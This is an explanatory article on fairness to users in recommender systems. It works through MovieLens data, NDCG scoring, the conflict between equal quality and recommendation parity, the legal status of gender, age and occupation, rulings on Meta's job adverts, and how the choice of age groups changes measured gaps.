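# Fairness to users in recommender systems: gender, age and occupation as sensitive attributes

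## Recommenders, their users and the MovieLens data

A recommender system picks a few items for each user from a catalogue too large to browse, such as films, songs, news articles or job adverts. It works mainly from records of what people did before, such as giving a film four stars (explicit feedback) or clicking on it (implicit feedback). Some groups of users may get worse or different recommendations because of who they are, a possibility researchers have studied in earnest since about 2017. In *Consumer-side Fairness in Recommender Systems*, Vassøy and Langseth (2023) found 47 peer-reviewed papers, published up to October 2022, that proposed ways to make recommenders fairer to their users.

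### From a table of ratings to a list of films

Most recommenders in this literature use collaborative filtering, which rests on the idea that people who agreed about some items will probably agree about others. The raw material is a table with a row for each user and a column for each item. Most of its cells are empty. In MovieLens 1M, the film-rating dataset on which much of the fairness research rests, only about 4% of the cells hold a rating. The recommender's job is to guess the rest. Here is a made-up table small enough to work through by hand:

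| | *Alien* | *Heat* | *Emma* | *Clueless* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Ben | 4 | ? | 2 | ? |
| Carla | 1 | 2 | 5 | 4 |

Matrix factorisation, a standard method, gives every user and every film a short list of numbers. To predict a rating, it multiplies each of the user's numbers by the film's corresponding number and adds the results. Suppose *Alien* has the numbers (2, 0), *Heat* (1.5, 0.5), *Emma* (0, 2) and *Clueless* (0.5, 1.5). Then (2.5, 0.5) for Ana and (0.5, 2.5) for Carla reproduce all eight of their ratings exactly. Ben rated *Alien* 4 and *Emma* 2, so twice Ben's first number must equal 4 and twice the second must equal 2, which gives (2, 1). The predicted rating is therefore 2 × 1.5 + 1 × 0.5 = 3.5 for *Heat* and 2.5 for *Clueless*, so the system recommends *Heat* to Ben.

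In practice, the film numbers are unknown at the start too. The training program starts with arbitrary values for all the numbers and adjusts them repeatedly until the products come close to the known ratings. Real models use many more than two numbers per user.

Ben's (2, 1) is a user representation, also called an embedding: the list of numbers by which the model stands for Ben. Nobody labelled the two numbers. In this toy the first happens to go with a liking for thrillers and the second with a liking for Jane Austen, simply because that is how the ratings fall. Neural-network and graph-based recommenders compute their embeddings differently, but they too end up with one for each user and each item, as Feng, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *RAID*, point out. (Some older methods do without them. A neighbourhood model averages the ratings of similar users, and a popularity model offers the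 most popular films to everybody.)

Once the system has a score for every film the user hasn't seen, it sorts the films from highest to lowest score and shows the first k, called the top-k list. Vassøy and Langseth say k is usually between 5 and 20 because people's attention runs out quickly.

### Scoring a list

Researchers mostly evaluate recommenders offline, using existing ratings. They hide some of each user's ratings, train the model on the rest, and check whether the hidden films appear in its top-k list. A common metric is NDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain), which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the films a user wants rank nearer the top.

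In the simplest version, a film counts 1 if the user wanted it and 0 if not. Each wanted film earns 1 divided by the base-2 logarithm of its position plus one, so that first place is worth 1, second place about 0.63 and third place 0.5. The sum is then divided by the best sum possible for that user. Take a list of three films for someone who wanted two films in all, and suppose those two stand first and third:

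$$\text{NDCG@3}=\frac{1+0+0.5}{1+0.63}=\frac{1.5}{1.63}\approx 0.92$$

The denominator is computed from the ideal list, which puts the wanted films first and second. If the recommender had ranked them second and third, the score would have been 1.13 / 1.63, or about 0.69.

Scores on real data are far lower than that. Boratto, Fenu and colleagues (2022), in *Consumer Fairness in Recommender Systems*, tested ten list-making recommenders on MovieLens 1M, hiding the most recent fifth of each user's ratings, and the best reached an NDCG of 0.140. Scores are low partly because offline tests usually count a film the user never rated as unwanted, even if the user would have loved it, as Rampisela (2026) describes in *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems*. The absolute score therefore means little, and researchers use it to compare models or groups of users. Comparisons between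 groups still need some care, because the tests may undercount wanted films more for one group than for another.

### Fairness to whom

A recommendation directly affects both the person who receives it and the person whose item it is. User-side fairness (or consumer fairness) concerns the person who receives it. *Fairness in Information Access Systems* (2021) gives the example of a job site on which women receive worse results than other users. Item-side fairness mostly concerns exposure, meaning how often an item appears in people's lists and how high up. A musician whose songs never appear earns no royalties from them. The same person can be on either side. A job seeker is a user when looking through job adverts, but an item when a recruiter asks the site for a ranked list of applicants.

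The other distinction is between group and individual fairness. Group fairness compares, for example, the average woman's recommendations with the average man's. Individual fairness usually means treating similar people similarly, which requires deciding what makes two people similar. Rampisela notes that there is no agreed way to decide this, and that most existing measures of individual fairness ignore similarity and record only how much results vary across all users. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2022) observe in *A Survey on the Fairness of Recommender Systems* that individual fairness is in theory a special case of group fairness in which every group has one member.

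Gender, age and occupation serve as sensitive attributes in user-side group fairness. A sensitive attribute is a fact about users that, under the fairness test, should not lead to worse or different treatment.

### Two aims, and why they conflict

"Worse" and "different" are separate complaints, and researchers have built a separate aim on each.

One aim is for recommendations to be equally good for every group, though the lists themselves may differ as much as people's tastes do. Boratto and colleagues call this aim "equity", and Ekstrand and Pera (2022), in *Matching Consumer Fairness Objectives & Strategies for RecSys*, call it "equity of utility". To test for it, a tester computes the average NDCG for women and for men and calls the difference the quality gap. Ekstrand and Pera point out that in most domains users do not compete for good recommendations, since a good film list for one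 person takes nothing from anyone else. They therefore regard the gap as a sign that the system is failing some of its users. Making everyone else's lists worse would shrink the gap without helping anyone.

The other aim is that recommendations should not depend on the attribute at all. This is recommendation parity, which Boratto and colleagues call "independence". In its strict form it requires, for every film, that

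$$P(\text{film recommended}\mid\text{woman})=P(\text{film recommended}\mid\text{man})$$

A looser form requires only that the overall distribution of predicted ratings be the same for women and men. Women can then get higher predictions for one film if men get correspondingly higher predictions for another. Neither form depends on whether users like the films recommended to them.

When tastes differ between the groups, the two aims come apart. Imagine a service with 100 women and 300 men that recommends one film to each person, either *Emma* or *Heat*. Of the women, 80% want *Emma* and 20% want *Heat*. Among the men the shares are reversed. Four possible recommenders give these results:

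| Recommender | Women shown *Emma* | Men shown *Emma* | Women who get the film they want | Men who get the film they want |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each person's own choice | 80% | 20% | 100% | 100% |
| *Heat* for everybody | 0% | 0% | 20% | 80% |
| *Emma* for a fifth of each group | 20% | 20% | 40% | 100% |
| *Emma* for half of each group | 50% | 50% | 70% | 70% |

The first recommender meets the standard of equal quality perfectly but falls far short of parity. A pure popularity model would recommend *Heat* to everybody, since 260 of the 400 users want it. Doing so satisfies parity completely but serves men four times as well as women. The third recommender pleases as many people as possible while satisfying parity, and because men are the majority, all of its wrong recommendations go to women. The last meets both standards, but three in ten people in each group get the wrong film when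 the system could have given everyone the right one.

Real data show something like the pattern in the second row. For the ten recommenders on MovieLens 1M, Boratto and colleagues measured the quality gap between men and women and also a Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is 0 when the predicted scores for the two groups have identical distributions and grows as they diverge. The popularity model tied for the lowest statistic, 0.007, but had the second-largest quality gap, 0.035 in men's favour. A matrix factorisation model of almost the same overall quality (an NDCG of 0.112 against 0.110) had less than half the gap, 0.016, but nearly five times the statistic, 0.033. A good result on one aim is therefore no evidence of a good result on the other, although a model can do poorly on both. UserKNN, a neighbourhood model, had a gap of 0.031 and a statistic of 0.074.

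Which aim deserves priority depends on what the system recommends. Recommending *Emma* to more women than men probably hurts no one, provided that the women who would rather have *Heat* get *Heat*. With jobs, the risk of harm is greater. Vassøy and Langseth warn that a recommender trained on past careers may link one gender to lower wages. Rampisela notes that two groups can get equally accurate recommendations whose contents still perpetuate a stereotype. For example, a woman who clicks on the nursing adverts she has always seen would count as well served if only accuracy were measured. The case for parity is strongest in areas like employment, where the past behaviour that the system learns from is part of what people object to.

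### Why leaving out gender is not enough

Keeping gender and age away from the model is known in the fairness literature as fairness through unawareness. Vassøy and Langseth report that researchers widely reject this remedy because other data carry the same information. For example, the toy table has no gender column, and matrix factorisation did not use one. But if women on the service tend to prefer *Emma*, Carla's (0.5, 2.5) already gives some indication of Carla's gender.

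The service with 400 users shows how strong such hints can be. Before seeing any behaviour, the odds that a user is a woman are 1 to 3, a probability of 25%. Women there are four times as likely as men to want *Emma* (80% against 20%), so for a user who wants it the odds rise to 4 to 3, or 57%. A second film with the same imbalance raises the odds to 16 to 3, or 84%, if the two preferences are otherwise unrelated. On the same assumption, a third raises them to 64 to 3, or above 95%. Real films rarely split the genders so sharply, and preferences overlap, so each film adds less evidence, though a typical user has rated dozens of films.

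Feng and colleagues, who study how to protect users from this kind of inference, report that earlier researchers predicted users' gender from film ratings with logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, and that later ones did better with small neural networks. Besides the classifier, this requires little more than some users whose gender is known, to train it on, and the ratings or embeddings of the other users. *A Closer Look on Gender Stereotypes in Movie Recommender Systems* (2025) also uses common beliefs about which genres men and women like, and lists advertisers, banks, insurers and criminals among those who might want the predictions. Attribute leakage is the extent to which a classifier can recover an attribute in this way, and some researchers try to remove it from the embeddings through training.

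Deleting the gender column also makes it impossible to compute the quality gap between women and men or to check parity. Testers need the attribute even when the model must not have it, and few public datasets contain both a large number of ratings and information about the people who gave them.

### What MovieLens records

MovieLens is a film recommendation website run by GroupLens, a research group at the University of Minnesota. Visitors rate films, the site recommends more, and GroupLens publishes the ratings for research. Boratto and colleagues managed to reproduce eight published methods for reducing unfairness to users, and the inventors of seven of them had tried their methods on MovieLens data. Only the two oldest of the four releases below are of use for such tests:

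| Release | Ratings | Users | Films | Facts about users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ML-100K | 100,000 | 943 | 1,682 | age in years, gender, occupation, postcode |
| ML-1M | 1,000,209 | 6,040 | about 3,900 | age bracket, gender, occupation, postcode |
| ML-10M | 10,000,054 | 71,567 | 10,681 | none |
| ML-20M | 20,000,263 | 138,493 | 27,278 | none |

The ratings in ML-100K date from September 1997 to April 1998, and GroupLens excluded users with incomplete demographic details from the release. GroupLens released ML-1M in February 2003, with data on users who joined MovieLens in 2000. From ML-10M on, the only information GroupLens provides about each user is an identification number. Researchers who want to test for fairness by age or occupation on MovieLens therefore have to use data from people who joined in 2000 or earlier.

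GroupLens's README for ML-1M lists the values each field can take. Gender is M or F. Age is one of seven brackets: under 18, 18–24, 25–34, 35–44, 45–49, 50–55, and 56 or over. The dataset stores each bracket as a single number, mostly its lower bound, but the code for "under 18" is 1, so anyone who reads the column as ages in years will treat every user under 18 as a one-year-old. Occupation is one of 21 codes, with categories such as academic and writer. Code 0 covers both "other" and "not specified", so it combines people with an unlisted job and people who preferred not to answer.

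Users provided their demographic details voluntarily, and GroupLens excluded those who provided none. It did not check the details, so any errors in users' stated age or gender carry over into fairness tests that rely on them. The data provide no way to estimate how many such errors there are.

Every user in all four releases has rated at least 20 films. *Data Pruning in Recommender Systems Research* quotes two reasons for this threshold that Joseph Konstan, one of the founders of MovieLens, gave in 2019. The first is that most studies need enough ratings per person to train on some and test on others. The second is that a new user's first ratings largely reflect which films the site's start-up routine presented. For most of the site's history, these were a mix of popular films and films chosen for how informative their ratings would be. The threshold also excludes everyone who tried the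 site briefly and left, including anyone who left because the recommendations were poor.

Konstan's second reason applies to some degree to the ratings that remain. *Our Model Achieves Excellent Performance on MovieLens* (Fan, Ji and colleagues, 2023) examined users who rated films between 2015 and 2018 and found that 49% of them entered all their ratings within a single day, and more than 85% within five days. Nobody watches dozens of films in a day, so these users were rating films from memory as they went through pages of titles that the site had chosen. Fan and colleagues therefore argue that the dataset records how people interact with MovieLens more than how they interact with films. Their figures come from a later version of the site than the one ML-1M users joined, and the numbers for 2000 may differ. But the earlier site also used its own predictions to decide which films to show,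 so if women and men in ML-1M rated different films, some of that difference may come from what an earlier recommender showed them.

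## Choosing which user attributes to treat as sensitive

A fairness test compares groups of users, so the tester must first decide which facts about users should make no difference. The ML-1M dataset records gender, age, occupation and postcode. A company with live users could also ask them about religion or disability. Testing every attribute is impractical, because each one adds personal data to hold and another comparison that can show a gap by chance. People usually pick an attribute for one of four reasons: a law forbids discrimination on it, unequal treatment would do serious harm in that domain, users object to its influence, or the dataset already includes it.

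Li, Chen and colleagues (2022) write in *Fairness in Recommendation* that there is no final answer to which features are sensitive, though the term usually means features that people cannot freely choose, such as sex, race and age. Occupation fits that description badly because people choose their jobs, even if schooling, health and money narrow the choice. Anyone who treats occupation as sensitive therefore needs some other reason.

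### What the law protects

A protected attribute is one on which a law forbids discrimination in some setting, so an attribute protected in one setting may not be protected in another. Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights has the broadest list of protected attributes, but the Charter mainly binds EU institutions and member states applying EU law. It affects companies mostly through the equality directives, which member states turn into national law. In the United States, the main federal laws against employment discrimination are Title VII of the Civil Rights Act and the Age Discrimination in Employment Act.

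| Law | Gender | Age | Occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Charter, Article 21 | listed, as sex | listed | not listed |
| EU equality directives | work, and goods and services | work only | not covered |
| US federal employment law | protected | protected from age 40 | not protected |

So a job site in either place has to consider gender and age, while a film service faces much less legal risk. The EU directive on goods and services covers sex, but it exempts the content of media and advertising, and it is unclear whether the exemption covers the order of a film list. No EU directive forbids a film service from serving older users worse, though national laws may be stricter.

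Very few places ban discrimination based on occupation. The Australian state of Victoria added "profession, trade or occupation" to its equal opportunity law in 2022, as part of decriminalising sex work. New York City forbids landlords to turn people away because of a lawful occupation. Neither rule has much to do with whether people in some occupations get better film recommendations than people in others.

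Data protection law uses a different list again. Article 9 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data: race and ethnicity, health, genetics, sexual orientation and sex life, political views, religion and philosophical belief, trade union membership, and biometric data used to identify someone. Gender, age and occupation are not on this list. A company still needs a legal basis for processing them, as it does for all personal data, but it does not have to meet the stricter conditions of Article 9.

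Those stricter conditions make it harder to test for racial bias, which requires some data on race. The EU's AI Act originally allowed only providers of high-risk systems to process special categories of data to find and correct bias. High-risk systems include those that target job adverts, but not ordinary film recommenders. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) extended the permission to providers of other AI systems and to deployers, the organisations that use a system, on the reasoning that harmful bias can arise there too. The change came into force on 27 July 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*.

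The permission, now in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *Article 4a*, is narrow. The organisation must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must restrict reuse, secure the data, control and document access, keep the data from other parties, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. It must also record why it needed them. Outside the high-risk class, the suspected bias must be likely to affect people's health and safety, damage their fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. A job site could probably argue that, but a film service that wanted to know whether its recommendations were worse for one ethnic group would find it harder. The article also does not require deployers, or anyone whose system is outside the high-risk class, to look for bias.

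Most academic experiments on ML-1M probably fall outside these rules, because the AI Act exempts systems built and used solely for scientific research (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The GDPR has no such blanket exemption. A separate proposal to amend the GDPR was still before the EU's legislators on 1 July 2026, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026). For now, a European company can test for gaps by gender, age or occupation far more easily than by race or religion. This is a legal reason to test the first three, unrelated to how much the gaps harm users.

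The EU's Digital Services Act focuses on profiling more than equality. Online platforms may not show adverts based on profiling with special-category data, or show any adverts based on profiling to people they are reasonably certain are minors. The largest platforms must also offer a version of each recommender that does not rely on profiling. Golunova (2025), in *Dutch court orders Meta to ensure Dutch users' right*, reports that the District Court of Amsterdam found on 2 October 2025 that Meta had broken the Act by failing to preserve users' choice of a chronological feed. Meta appealed, and a note from the Dutch government's Directoraat-generaal Economie en Digitalisering gave the hearing date as 26 January 2026.

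The law requires platforms to treat minors differently from adults. Applying recommendation parity to every age bracket in ML-1M, including the under-18s, would require a film service to recommend the same films to children as to adults.

### Harm in films and in job adverts

Vassøy and Langseth accept that learned social roles may partly explain why men and women like different films, but a skewed list of jobs can do more harm than a skewed list of films. Tests of job adverts on Facebook have found that this concern is real.

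Global Witness, a campaign organisation based in Britain, paid to advertise real vacancies from the job site Indeed on Facebook, using gender-neutral pictures and wording, and checked after about a week who had seen them. Berty Bannor, a lawyer at the Dutch women's rights organisation Bureau Clara Wichmann, said in Anadolu Ajansı's *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi* (2026) that Facebook had shown adverts for electricians and repair workers mainly to men, and adverts for teachers and hairdressers mainly to women. Global Witness ran such experiments in the Netherlands, France, India, Ireland, the United Kingdom and South Africa, and said that it found similar biases around the world, according to a report carried by the Texas broadcaster KVIA. Since the adverts were neutral, the skew must have arisen in delivery. The experiments could not separate the possible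 causes, such as the algorithm's predictions of who would click and the competing bids of other advertisers.

Bureau Clara Wichmann and the French organisation Fondation des Femmes complained to regulators. On 18 February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Meta's Irish subsidiary had discriminated indirectly on the basis of gender, according to MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*. Indirect discrimination occurs when a seemingly neutral practice puts one group at a particular disadvantage without good justification. Meta argued that the Netherlands had no jurisdiction over it. According to KVIA's report, Meta lost partly because it failed to show that its algorithm did not discriminate, and the institute told it to revise the algorithm.

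France's equality body, the Défenseur des droits, reached a similar decision on 10 October 2025. It found that the system "treats users of the Facebook platform differently because of their gender" (quoted in HCAMag's *Regulator rules that Facebook's job ads algorithm is discriminatory*) and gave Meta three months to fix the problem. Meta rejected the decision, according to Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025). Neither body is a court or can fine the company.

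Law and harm both give reasons to treat gender as sensitive in job adverts. The case for age is less clear. Bannor told Anadolu Ajansı that the tests had also found some adverts going more to certain age groups, and that Meta had admitted at the hearing that its algorithm uses age, along with gender, interests and location. Yet the Dutch institute did not find age discrimination. A difference in who sees an advert is therefore a reason to investigate, but a regulator may still decide that it is legal.

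Global Witness measured who saw each advert, not whether they were pleased with it, so its test was closer to recommendation parity than to a quality gap. That seems the right test here, since people's clicks may only reflect what Facebook has shown them before.

A job site needs to know what people do for a living to recommend suitable jobs. Parity by occupation therefore makes little sense there, though the site could still check that its recommendations are as good for cleaners as for lawyers. In insurance or credit, the worry would be that a person's job stands in for income or class.

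Potential harm can also be a reason to treat attributes other than gender, age and occupation as sensitive. *Digital Discrimination in Dating Apps and the Dutch Breeze case* (de Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2025) reports that in 2023 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights decided that Breeze, a Dutch dating app, was justified in suspecting its own algorithm of discriminating against dark-skinned users and had to prevent this. A tester at Breeze who checked only those three attributes would have missed the problem. Postcode also deserves more suspicion. Bannor pointed out that poorer people tend to live in particular neighbourhoods, so a system that uses location could end up showing them mostly adverts for manual work.

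### What users ask for

The obvious alternative is to ask users which attributes should not affect their recommendations. Rampisela notes that stakeholders in a recommender may disagree about what is fair, and users clearly have a claim to be heard.

Users mostly see only their own lists. A woman who never gets an advert for a mechanic's job has no way of knowing that men are shown it, and Global Witness had to buy adverts to find out. Complaints therefore tend to come from organisations that have the money and expertise to investigate and already campaign on a particular attribute. Two women's organisations, for example, brought the Meta complaints. A campaign on behalf of clerical workers who get poor film recommendations seems unlikely, even if the gap were large.

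Users of the same age or gender may also want opposite things. One 60-year-old might welcome recommendations of 1960s films, while another might resent the assumption that they like them. Some researchers therefore let each user choose which attributes the model must ignore. This respects individual wishes but doesn't tell a tester which groups to compare, because a gap between older and younger users exists whether or not any of them minds the system knowing their age.

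Complaints are good evidence that an attribute needs testing, but I would not put much weight on their absence.

### What the datasets contain

In practice, the choice often comes down to what someone recorded. These are some of the datasets that Li and colleagues list as usable for research on fairness:

| Dataset | Domain | Users | Facts about users |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML-1M | films | 6,040 | gender, age, occupation |
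| Last.fm | music | 120,322 | gender, age, country |
| Alibaba | shopping | 49 million | gender, age |
| Amazon Electronics | shopping | 1.16 million | gender (predicted) |
| RentTheRunway | clothing rental | 105,508 | age |
| Insurance | insurance policies | 1,231 | gender, marital status, occupation |
| XING 2017 | jobs | 1.4 million | job title, membership, location and others |

Gender and age would matter most in the job dataset, but Li and colleagues name neither among its features. Insurance recommendations can also have serious consequences for users, but the insurance dataset contains only 5,382 interactions with 21 policies, or about four interactions per person.

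Of the 47 studies in Vassøy and Langseth's survey, 27 used MovieLens and eight used various Last.fm datasets. No other dataset with sensitive attributes appeared in more than three. One study used recruitment data, which are not public and have no sensitive attributes, and a Facebook dataset on college majors is no longer distributed. Of the 19 datasets in Vassøy and Langseth's table of sensitive attributes, 13 have gender, eight have age and three have occupation. The count for occupation may be too high, because they mark Last.fm as having it, while Li and colleagues list country instead.

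Critics can fairly object that researchers are protecting whatever attributes the data contain. Researchers chose film ratings because they were available, not because women were suffering from bad film recommendations. Companies are reluctant to publish data on jobs or credit, partly because outsiders have identified people in supposedly anonymous data, so research has concentrated on areas where the stakes are low. Vassøy and Langseth complain of a "conspicuous lack of relevant datasets" and add that many of the existing ones are getting old.

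The usual defence of ML-1M is that shared data let readers compare different teams' methods for shrinking the gender gap, which they could not do if each team used its own private data. Vassøy and Langseth grant this, but warn that good results on one dataset may not carry over to others. Comparability is a good reason to test methods on ML-1M, but a much weaker reason to choose gender as the sensitive attribute, because narrowing the gender gap in film ratings does not show that this was the gap most worth narrowing.

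Data availability only partly explains which attributes researchers choose. ML-1M records both gender and occupation for its users, yet researchers rarely use occupation. Vassøy and Langseth attribute this to its many categories and their very uneven sizes, which make results hard to measure and possibly misleading.

### Binary, guessed and missing gender

The gender field in ML-1M allows only M or F, and most studies of other datasets also split users into male and female. Non-binary users of MovieLens had to pick one of the two or leave the field blank. Tests on these data therefore can't detect poor service to non-binary people. Even if the data identified non-binary users, there would often be too few of them for a reliable average. In these tests, "no gender gap" means no gap between users recorded as men and users recorded as women.

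Some researchers add gender labels to datasets that lack them. Li and colleagues point out that the gender labels in Amazon Electronics are predicted, and one team in Vassøy and Langseth's survey guessed the gender of users of Yelp, a review site, from their names. Another team avoided guessing by collecting Reddit users who had stated their gender in communities that require it, but this limited the study to people who join such communities.

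Guessing tends to hide gaps. Take the service with 100 women and 300 men again, and suppose the average NDCG is 0.10 for women and 0.14 for men, a gap of 0.04. A program guesses gender and gets 10% of each group wrong. It labels 120 people as women, of whom 90 are women and 30 are men. It labels 280 as men, of whom 270 are men and 10 are women. If the mislabelled people are served as well as others of their gender, the tester will see

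$$\frac{270\times0.14+10\times0.10}{280}-\frac{90\times0.10+30\times0.14}{120}\approx0.139-0.110=0.029$$

The measured gap between men and women shrinks by more than a quarter, even though the program labels nine in ten users correctly. Mislabelling distorts the smaller group most, because a small share of the men makes up a large share of the people labelled as women.

In practice, errors in guessing gender may hide unfair treatment. A program that guesses from purchases will tend to label as women those whose shopping looks typical of women, and a recommender may serve those women well. The women it serves badly would then be counted in the men's average. Guessing someone's gender without asking is also an intrusion in itself, and a person may have left the field blank on purpose.

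Excluding users who left an attribute blank does not solve the problem of missing data, because they may differ from users who disclosed it. Some training methods can work when only some users disclose the attribute, but measuring an ordinary gap in recommendation quality between groups requires a label for each person compared. This requirement conflicts with privacy. Li and colleagues describe the conflict in federated learning, where user data stay on people's own devices, but measuring fairness usually means collecting the attributes that this arrangement aims to protect.

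### When a recommender may use the attribute

A recommender may still use a sensitive attribute, depending on the definition of fairness. If the goal is equal recommendation quality across groups, a model may use gender to improve recommendations for the worse-served group. Under strict parity, any use of gender that changes one group's recommendations counts as unfair.

The law also allows some uses of sensitive attributes. According to the Défenseur des droits (2020), a company may consider age in bank lending or health in insurance if doing so is proportionate to a legitimate purpose. It contrasted these examples with criteria such as sex and origin. Using age to keep adult films away from children is easy to justify, as is using occupation to match vacancies to qualifications.

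The main argument for using gender to recommend films for adults is that it improves the recommendations. Slokom, Özgöbek and Larson (2022) tested this in *Gender In Gender Out*. They trained a factorisation machine, a relative of matrix factorisation that can use extra facts about each user, first without any attribute and then with one at a time. Each recommendation list had 50 films, and they tested the model on the most recent tenth of the interactions. They worked out each user's US state from the postcode.

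| Attribute given to the model | NDCG on ML-100K | NDCG on ML-1M | Different films recommended on ML-1M |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0888 | 0.0743 | 1,988 |
| Gender | 0.1042 | 0.0731 | 1,703 |
| Age | 0.1002 | 0.0718 | 1,583 |
| Occupation | 0.0980 | 0.0715 | 1,606 |
| State | 0.1015 | 0.0768 | 2,002 |

On ML-100K, every attribute improved the recommendations, and gender raised NDCG by 17%. On ML-1M, gender, age and occupation each made the recommendations 2% to 4% worse. These losses are small, so the safer reading is that the three attributes brought no benefit. The results may differ because ML-100K had only 845 users after filtering, against 5,755 for ML-1M, and a model with little behavioural data may gain more from user attributes. The experiment did not test that explanation.

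The ML-1M model also recommended 14% fewer different films across all users when it used gender, and 20% fewer when it used age, perhaps because it relied on each group's favourites.

Slokom and colleagues then tried to predict users' gender from the recommendation lists alone, using a logistic regression classifier. They scored it by macro-averaged F1, which gives both genders equal weight, so always guessing "man" scored only about 0.42 on both datasets. On ML-100K the classifier scored 0.49 when the recommender had not used gender and 0.53 when it had. On ML-1M it scored 0.50 in both cases, to two decimals. The lists therefore contained weak information about gender whether or not the recommender had used it. On ML-1M, adding gender barely increased that information and did not improve the recommendations.

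A film service that wants to use gender should therefore have to show a benefit on its own data. An average over all users, which Slokom and colleagues report, would not be enough, because better recommendations for men could hide worse ones for women.

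## Sorting ages and occupations into groups

To test fairness by age or occupation, a tester must decide which groups of users to compare. In ML-1M the comparison is obvious for gender, but a tester can combine the seven age brackets and 21 occupation codes in many ways. Researchers call each group a bin, and the choice of bins can change whether the same recommendations look fair.

### Ways to divide ages

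The simplest bins each cover the same number of years. *Privacy Preserving Recommendation System Based on Groups* (2013) nearly does this for ML-100K, with ten-year bins between two open-ended ones: under 21, 21–30, 31–40, 41–50 and over 50. Such bins are easy to understand, and moving up one bin always means about ten years. But on a site with mostly young users, nearly everyone falls into one or two bins, and the average for the oldest bin may be based on only a few people.

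A tester can instead sort users by age and split them into groups of equal size. Each group's average is then based on the same number of people, so chance affects all the averages about equally. But the age boundaries depend on who uses the site. The oldest group might start at 34 on a music service and at 60 on a news site, so results from the two are hard to compare.

Legal thresholds, such as the age of 40 in US employment law, suit a job site assessing its risk of losing a lawsuit, but they have little to do with when people's tastes change. Life stages (school, university, working life, retirement) give a better reason to expect different needs, although people reach them at different ages and some never retire.

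Official statistical classes make it easy to compare a site's users with the population, because a statistics office has already counted the people in each class. In *Stairway to Fairness*, Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues (2025) divided ML-1M users into 18–24, 25–49 and 50 or over, citing the age classifications of the UK's 2021 census. However, there is no reason to think 50 is a better boundary than 45 for studying film-watching on an American website in 2000.

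Groups of equal size seem the best starting point for finding a problem that nobody has described, because they avoid averages based on very few people. Legal thresholds are better for answering a legal question, and official classes are better for comparing users with the population.

### What the ML-1M brackets allow

The 6,040 users fall into the seven brackets as follows:

| Age bracket | Years covered | Users | Share |
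|---|---|---|---|
| Under 18 | open | 222 | 3.7% |
| 18–24 | 7 | 1,103 | 18.3% |
| 25–34 | 10 | 2,096 | 34.7% |
| 35–44 | 10 | 1,193 | 19.8% |
| 45–49 | 5 | 550 | 9.1% |
| 50–55 | 6 | 496 | 8.2% |
| 56 or over | open | 380 | 6.3% |

Anyone can check these counts by tallying the age column of the users file. The statistical language R also has a table of all 6,040 users, described in RDocumentation's *USR*.

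The brackets are uneven both in years and in number of users. Users chose a bracket and never gave their exact age, so a tester can merge neighbouring brackets but cannot split one. This limits the possible boundaries to 18, 25, 35, 45, 50 and 56. A tester cannot divide users at 40, because the 1,193 people aged 35–44 fall on both sides of it, or at 65, a common retirement age, because everyone aged 56 and over is in the same bracket.

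Merging 45–49 with 50–55 gives an 11-year group of 1,046 users, about as wide as the two ten-year groups before it. Groups with equal numbers of users are harder to form because more than a third of users are aged 25–34. The most even split into four groups is under 25 (1,325 users), 25–34 (2,096), 35–44 (1,193) and 45 or over (1,426).

Splitting users into two groups at age 35 gives 3,421 younger and 2,619 older users (43.4%). Splitting at 45 leaves only 1,426 people (23.6%) in the older group. The three adult groups used by Rampisela and colleagues would contain 1,103, 3,839 and 876 people if applied to the whole dataset. The middle group would include two-thirds of the adults and put 25-year-olds with 49-year-olds.

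Users' ratings give some idea of which brackets belong together. In the GroupLens data, the average rating for children's films is 3.24 among under-18s, 3.29 at 18–24 and 3.43 at 25–34. It then levels off at 3.52, 3.53 and 3.56 in the three brackets from 35 to 55, and reaches 3.62 among the oldest users. For this genre, merging everyone from 35 to 55 would hide little, while an "under 35" group would combine people with noticeably different opinions. The pattern differs for dramas, which under-18s rate higher (3.79) than users aged 18–24 do (3.72). *From Social to Individuals* (2018), which models the preferences of all seven brackets separately, finds that users begin to enjoy love stories at 25–34.

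So no single set of boundaries suits every genre. Ratings are also imperfect evidence of taste. In nine of the first ten genres in alphabetical order, the oldest bracket gives higher average ratings than the youngest, so older users may simply rate films more generously. Two groups with similar tastes can still get recommendations of different quality, for instance if one has rated far fewer films.

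### One set of scores, several age gaps

An invented example shows how much the age boundary can matter. Suppose a recommender's average NDCG is 0.10 for under-18s, 0.14 for users aged 18–24, 0.15 for 25–34, 0.14 for 35–44, 0.12 for 45–49, 0.11 for 50–55 and 0.08 for 56 or over. The number of users in each group comes from ML-1M.

To get the average for everyone under 35, the tester weights each bracket by its number of users:

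$$\frac{222\times0.10+1103\times0.14+2096\times0.15}{3421}\approx0.144$$

The same calculation for users aged 35 or over gives 0.121, so the quality gap is 0.022 before rounding. Grouping users differently gives different gaps. When there are more than two groups, the gap here is the difference between the best-served and worst-served groups.

| Groups compared | Users | Average NDCG (invented) | Gap |
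|---|---|---|---|
| Under 25 / 25 or over | 1,325 / 4,715 | 0.133 / 0.134 | 0.001 |
| Under 35 / 35 or over | 3,421 / 2,619 | 0.144 / 0.121 | 0.022 |
| Under 45 / 45 or over | 4,614 / 1,426 | 0.143 / 0.106 | 0.037 |
| Under 56 / 56 or over | 5,660 / 380 | 0.138 / 0.080 | 0.058 |
| 18–24 / 25–49 / 50 or over | 1,103 / 3,839 / 876 | 0.140 / 0.143 / 0.097 | 0.046 |
| All seven brackets | 222 to 2,096 each | 0.080 to 0.150 | 0.070 |

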